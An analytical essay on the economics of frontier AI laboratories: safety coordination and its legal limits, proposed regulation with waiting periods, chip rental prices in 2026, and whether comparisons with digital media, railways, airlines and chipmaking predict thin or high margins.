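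Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also warned that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. In the ebook case, publishers broke the law by jointly seeking terms that each could have sought alone. A court might be more lenient towards an agreement on safety, but laboratories that jointly postponed new products would be taking a legal risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that laboratories cooperate on safety research, which would be easier to defend legally but would not limit their speed.

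Even a lawful agreement would be hard to keep. Suppose both laboratories promise to train normally, and each will accelerate forever if it catches the other cheating. A laboratory that cheats gains $3 billion once and then loses $3 billion in every later round. The agreement holds if a dollar in the next round is worth at least 50 cents now. If cheating takes two rounds to discover, the threshold rises to 71 cents. Training happens in private, so cheating would take longer to notice than a price cut, which rivals can see the same day. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants in every laboratory could shorten that delay.

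In November Amodei proposed making the rules law. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the plan includes risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot. This is a good objection to audits. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would be less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up with $200 million in sales. The objection applies less to the waiting period, which burdens companies with frontier models most. A law could also exempt the small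 custom models that worried Sacks, though VandeHei and Allen point out that these models worry safety advocates too.

The wait could still help the leaders, because it would stop a laboratory from using a new model to build another, but not from selling it. If a 75-day wait delayed every rival's next model by the full 75 days, a lead worth $600 million a month would bring in another $1.5 billion. This gives some support to the objection to self-regulation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked for it to slow down.

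Sacks had earlier argued that laboratories worried about speed could slow down on their own, and that they should be disciplined by product liability instead of an approval system (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In the game, a laboratory that slows down alone makes $1 billion instead of $4 billion. Liability would change that only if the laboratory expected to pay for the harm it caused, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation.

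A rule on one part of development may also lead laboratories to compete harder in another. When Gan's model required each laboratory to use 25 per cent of its computing for safety instead of 5 per cent, the laboratories raised the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75 to 54 per cent. The agreement that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September has a similar weakness, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of development. A waiting period limits speed, but laboratories could still compete by buying more chips.

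### Motives other than profit

Laboratories would probably still race to some extent if leads earned them no money. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that Anthropic can persuade other companies to adopt safer practices more easily if it leads, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". It also says Anthropic has at times given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic's attempt to lead makes others race too, and that it could influence them from second place. This motive for racing depends on having the best model, not on charging a high price for it, so cheaper tokens would weaken it only by leaving less money for research.

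Some spending is commercial but has little to do with current margins. OpenAI's expected cash shortfall to 2030 makes sense only if investors think leadership will eventually be worth far more than a few months of higher prices. Moonshot gives up margin by releasing the weights of its best models. It may be seeking reputation, or trying to weaken its American rivals, as Microsoft weakened Netscape by giving away a browser.

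National rivalry is different, because a government may want its country's laboratories to lead even if they all lose money. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep American restrictions on chip exports to China while negotiating with it on safety. A law that applied only to American laboratories could end the race among them without ending the race with China. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind, so a 90-day wait could use up most of the American lead if Chinese laboratories did not wait too. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That may be true of chips, but a three-month lead in models leaves little time for a long wait.

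## Where the comparison with digital media fails

Publishers, record companies and software firms can supply another customer at almost no cost, sell the same work for years, and earn most of their money by selling their products rather than using them. None of this is quite true of AI laboratories. Their customers also often buy models to do work they would otherwise pay people to do. Some of these differences let laboratories charge more than the older sellers could, and others push prices down.

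### Full servers

A record company never has to turn away one listener to serve another, but an AI laboratory does when its servers are full. Suppose a laboratory can produce a million tokens for 42 cents of server time, and a customer offers $4 for them. If the laboratory has idle servers, it gains $3.58. If its servers are full and another customer would pay $10 for the same capacity, it gives up a $10 sale to serve the first. Economists call the value of the best alternative given up the opportunity cost.

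Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* that opportunity cost now constrains AI companies more than marginal cost does. Companies run their chips all the time, so they mainly have to decide what to use them for. Microsoft's finance chief said its cloud business, Azure, would have grown by more than 40 per cent if it had received all the chips installed in two recent quarters, but Microsoft had put its own products and research first.

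Limited capacity can hold prices up, as Kreps and Scheinkman described. Suppose customers would buy 100 trillion tokens a month at $5 per million, and 20 trillion fewer for each extra dollar. Two laboratories sell equally good tokens, and each can produce 50 trillion a month, so at $5 both are full. A laboratory that cut its price to $4.99 would attract customers it could not serve. If it raised its price to $6, customers would want 80 trillion tokens, of which its rival would supply 50 trillion. The laboratory would sell the remaining 30 trillion, and its monthly revenue would fall from $250 million to $180 million. The price therefore stays at $5, far above the cost of producing the tokens. If each laboratory adds a quarter more capacity, the price falls to $3.75.

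Scarcity also makes gross margins harder to interpret. The 42-cent figure assumes a rent of $3 an hour for each chip. In late November SpaceX was asking small customers for $10 to $12 an hour. At $11, the same million tokens would cost $1.53. A laboratory that sold them for $2 while renting chips on an old $3 contract would report a gross margin of 79 per cent, but only 24 per cent if it counted what it could earn by renting out the chips. Part of the high margins of 2026 may therefore come from booking chips early, which any company could have profited from without a good model.

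### Chip rents in late 2026

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip rents, compared renting a cluster of chips in spring 2026 to "trying to buy drugs" in *The Great GPU Shortage*. According to Parekh, the rent for Nvidia's B200 chip rose 48 per cent from late August to late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49 per cent. A laboratory that rented all its chips at current prices would have needed to get 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip to keep the same margin.

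Laboratories cut prices to win each other's customers even though chips were scarce. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) concludes that providing AI already costs more than customers pay for it, and that the gap is growing. That goes too far, because laboratories rent many of their chips under older, cheaper contracts and newer models need less computing for the same work.

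Contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell by 10 per cent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to SemiAnalysis data reported in 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and Google, had been asking about $15 an hour for small clusters before it cut its price. When Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, SpaceX offered them to others at about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply", and brokers quoted in its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* said that some start-ups were quietly trying to sublet servers. The B200's average rent still rose in November, probably because it peaked early in the month before falling by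 about 9 per cent.

SpaceX's Elon Musk said that only clusters of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, and that rents for large clusters with fast connections were still rising (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). Musk is not a neutral observer, because he has chips to rent out, but SpaceX was also trying to rent other companies' chips to run its Grok model so that it could keep its own Colossus 2 data centre for training. Laboratories can usually serve customers from small clusters but need large ones for training. If Musk is right, supplying tokens will get cheaper while the fixed cost of the next model keeps rising, which would hurt laboratories in a price war.

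Nvidia's partners are adding more than 600 megawatts of computing capacity, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and new American export rules have freed about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Narayanan and Kapur expect the scarcity to be temporary, but they say SemiAnalysis holds the opposite view, that it will keep laboratories' margins high. One month of falling rents is too little evidence to decide between these views, and SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply rather than weak demand. Still, with this much new capacity coming, scarcity will probably support token prices less in 2027.

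### Recovering the cost in months

A successful album can sell for decades, while a new model usually overtakes an AI model within months. Suppose a product costs F to make, and its monthly margin starts at M and halves every h months. Over its life it earns M × h/ln 2, so to recover its cost it needs

M = 0.69 × F/h

An album catalogue that cost $1 billion, with a margin that halves every five years, has to earn about $12 million in its first month to recover that cost. A model that cost the same, with a margin that halves every four months, has to earn about $173 million. Lerner's rule implies that the laboratory cannot charge more just because it needs the money.

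Copying does less harm to AI laboratories because models become outdated quickly. A pirated copy of a 1999 album can still replace a sale today, but an imitation of last year's best model competes mostly with models the laboratory already sells cheaply. This helps only laboratories that keep producing better models.

Narayanan and Kapur call this an "upgrade treadmill" and contrast it with business software, whose makers can spread development costs over decades. If progress slowed, each model would sell for longer and laboratories could spend less on research, but open-weight models would catch up and stay level. On balance, the short life of models reduces laboratories' pricing power.

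### Competing with wages

A music fan weighs a $12.99 subscription against other entertainment, while an employer can compare an AI agent with a salary. Suppose an agent attempts a task that would take a programmer a day, at $800, and an hour of checking the result costs $100. If the agent succeeds half the time, it saves the employer an average of $400 in labor, or $300 after the cost of checking. If it succeeds nine times in ten, it saves $620 after checking. The higher success rate more than doubles the most the employer would pay, and both figures are far above the $11.78 that the long coding session cost on Claude Fable 5.1.

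The laboratory can collect only a small part of this if customers have a good alternative. If a cheaper model succeeds eight times in ten, it saves the employer $540, so the better model can cost at most $80 more per task. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans puts the price of a token between the seller's marginal cost and the buyer's return. That range can be very wide when AI replaces labour, and competition determines where the price falls within it.

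The agents that Narayanan and Kapur expect laboratories to embed in companies, such as Anthropic's Claude Tag, could bring in more revenue, because employers spend far more on wages than on software. But employers may resist depending on an agent they cannot replace. Customers may be less sensitive to price where it is hard to tell good work from bad, as with legal advice, because they then choose a supplier by reputation and are slow to switch. This applies less to code, which customers can often test.

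Better agents have already raised what customers will pay. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* dates the change to December 2025, when agents "began to really work", after a year of poor margins for model makers. But Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that the companies using AI most were also slowing their spending fastest. Many had found that a cheap model could do much of the work.

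Peterson estimated that if customers spent $5 trillion in 2036 on AI software and services, including finished work, the two largest independent laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, would together need 56 per cent of it to justify their spring valuations in the reference case. With a lower discount rate and higher margins, they would need 15 per cent. Replacing labour makes a $5 trillion market more plausible, but a 56 per cent share would still require a lot of pricing power.

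### Models that laboratories keep for themselves

Unlike a record company, which earns nothing from a song it never releases, an AI laboratory can use an unreleased model in its own research. Suppose a laboratory could sell all its computing capacity for $1 billion a month but uses 8 per cent of it to run its best model on research. It gives up $80 million a month, or $480 million over six months. If the next model arrives a month earlier as a result, and a month in the lead is worth $600 million, the laboratory is $120 million better off.

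OpenAI has said that it wants to build an automated AI researcher, and Anthropic reports that its models write a large part of the code for their successors. Private use of models could therefore widen a laboratory's lead and strengthen the incentive to race. It may also lead public comparisons to understate how far ahead the laboratories are, because the three-month lag of the best open-weight model is measured against models that customers can buy.

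Anthropic initially offered its Mythos model only to a limited group of companies. It said that Mythos had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities and that defenders needed time to fix them. Thompson accepted that the danger could be real but pointed out that Anthropic also had commercial reasons. It was short of computing capacity, and a wider release would have made distillation easier. Thompson argued that distillation also makes it harder for laboratories to get chips, because good open-weight models give other companies a reason to rent them. Both the safety and commercial reasons favoured a limited release, so the decision is weak evidence of which mattered more.

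An AI company can also use its model to develop other products to sell. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran in its automated laboratory, and the two companies reported a 40 per cent cut in the cost of producing one protein. Ginkgo sells the resulting product, and neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI receives a share. Anthropic has reportedly bought a biotechnology start-up, Coefficient Bio. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, is developing its own drugs.

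A patent on a new drug would give an AI laboratory an exclusive right that it lacks over its model's answers. Patenting drugs may be the best way for a laboratory to turn a short-lived lead into lasting pricing power. But drug trials take years and most candidates fail, so drug patents will do little for laboratories' margins in the next few years.

### Mobile networks, railways and chip factories

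Other writers have compared AI with industries that need constant investment in equipment. Evans prefers comparisons with mobile data and chip manufacturing, while Narayanan and Kapur studied railways, electricity, telecoms, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. The table gives five of these comparisons, with the margins each would suggest for AI.

| Industry | What its owners earned | Suggested AI margins | Evidence from 2026 |
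|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile data | About $1 trillion a year in revenue, but share prices have gone nowhere in 20 years | Low | Token use grew much faster than spending in the autumn |
| Airlines | Typical net margins of 2 to 4 per cent | Low | OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices to win customers |
| Telecoms and fibre, late 1990s | A 186,000-fold rise in capacity, followed by a fall of about $2 trillion in market value | Low, after a crash | Chip rents fell in November, but demand was still growing |
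| Cloud computing | Good margins, because customers find it hard to leave | High for laboratories that can hold on to customers | Customers had guaranteed Anthropic less than 11 weeks of sales |
| Chip manufacturing | $53 billion in 2025 for TSMC, which is almost alone at the frontier | High for one or two survivors | Several laboratories remained within months of one another |

Evans considers fibre a poor match for AI. Telecoms companies built their fibre networks far ahead of demand, and most of the cost was digging trenches, so carrying more traffic later was cheap. AI companies have been short of capacity and have to buy more chips as use grows. Mobile operators also have to pay for more capacity as traffic rises, and they sell data by the gigabyte, which gives customers little idea of what they are getting. Phone networks carried vastly more data over 20 years, but companies that built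 services on top of them earned most of the profit.

Chip manufacturing is the most encouraging comparison for a leading laboratory. The cost of an advanced factory has doubled roughly every four years, and the number of companies competing at the frontier has fallen from dozens to one. Yet TSMC's profit was less than half of Apple's, and only about a seventh of the $367 billion in annual cash that Anthropic would need in ten years in Peterson's reference case. Anthropic's investors are therefore assuming that it will earn much more than a company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips.

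### Did regulation keep margins low?

Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, agrees that the owners of railways, power grids and telephone networks kept little of the value they created, but explains it differently. Regulators eventually limited what railways and electricity companies could charge. The owners also could not see which customers used their services most profitably, and they faced large barriers to entering those customers' businesses. AI companies face none of these limits, so Kshirsagar expects the big cloud companies, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, to capture more of the gains. Narayanan and Kapur, writing later, acknowledge this disagreement and use Bertrand's model as a separate reason to expect thin margins.

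Regulation cannot be the whole explanation. By Kshirsagar's own account, American railway regulation took effect only about 20 years after the law of 1887, and many railways had failed before then. The United States began to deregulate air fares in 1978, yet airlines still earn thin margins. Kshirsagar's explanation works better for electricity, where regulators capped the prices of local monopolies.

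The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Laboratories now compete with their customers by selling coding tools, as one would expect from Kshirsagar's argument. But token prices fell sharply without any regulator forcing them down. Cloud marketplaces kept about 8 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, though the cloud companies also earn money by renting chips to Anthropic. SpaceX, which is outside the partnerships Kshirsagar describes, has become one of Anthropic's main suppliers.

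Kshirsagar also says that an AI crash, unlike the telecoms crash, would not leave behind cheap equipment for newcomers, because AI chips last only one to three years. That looks too pessimistic. The H200 went on sale in 2024, and rented at $5 an hour, it would still bring in about $44,000 a year if it were never idle. But its value could drop quickly once newer chips are plentiful.

Kshirsagar and Chen argue in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2026) that cloud companies and their partner laboratories spread the cost of chips over too many years in their accounts, which makes low prices look sustainable while businesses are choosing suppliers. A $30,000 chip costs $6,000 a year over five years but $15,000 a year over two. On this view, the low prices of 2026 are meant to win customers who will later find it hard to leave. Narayanan and Kapur would expect the same low prices from ordinary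 competition, so the price cuts do not favour either account. The evidence to tell them apart will come when customers try to switch suppliers.

### Choosing cases after the outcome is known

Evans thinks analogies have no predictive value. Many people expected Android phones to beat the iPhone because Windows, which ran on computers from many manufacturers, had beaten the Mac. Evans notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the company to both Windows and an electricity utility within six months. Windows earned very high margins, while regulators usually limit what electricity utilities can earn.

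Six industries are also too few to support a general rule. Owners in four of Narayanan and Kapur's six ended up with thin margins. If the six were a random sample, and every possible rate of thin margins had seemed equally likely beforehand, there would be a 90 per cent chance that the true rate is between 34 and 87 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger, because nobody picked these industries at random and their outcomes were already known.

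Narayanan and Kapur attribute the two exceptions to cloud computing becoming more like software and TSMC becoming a near-monopoly. Both explanations are reasonable, but almost any profitable industry would fit one of them in hindsight. Their rule is therefore hard to disprove, and the support for it comes mostly from the economic theory.

Ebooks, recorded music and software are a weak sample because they leave out digital products whose prices fell to almost nothing, such as telephone directories on CD-ROM and web browsers. The cases are more useful for identifying what kept prices up or pushed them down, and then checking whether the same conditions apply to AI.

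Chip rents could provide such a check in 2027. In the earlier example, a million tokens cost the laboratory $1.53 when a chip rents for $11 an hour. If the rent fell to $7, they would cost it 97 cents. A laboratory that could still charge about $2 would have pricing power that did not depend on scarce chips. If competition forced its price down to about $1.44, its customers would have received the whole 56-cent saving.
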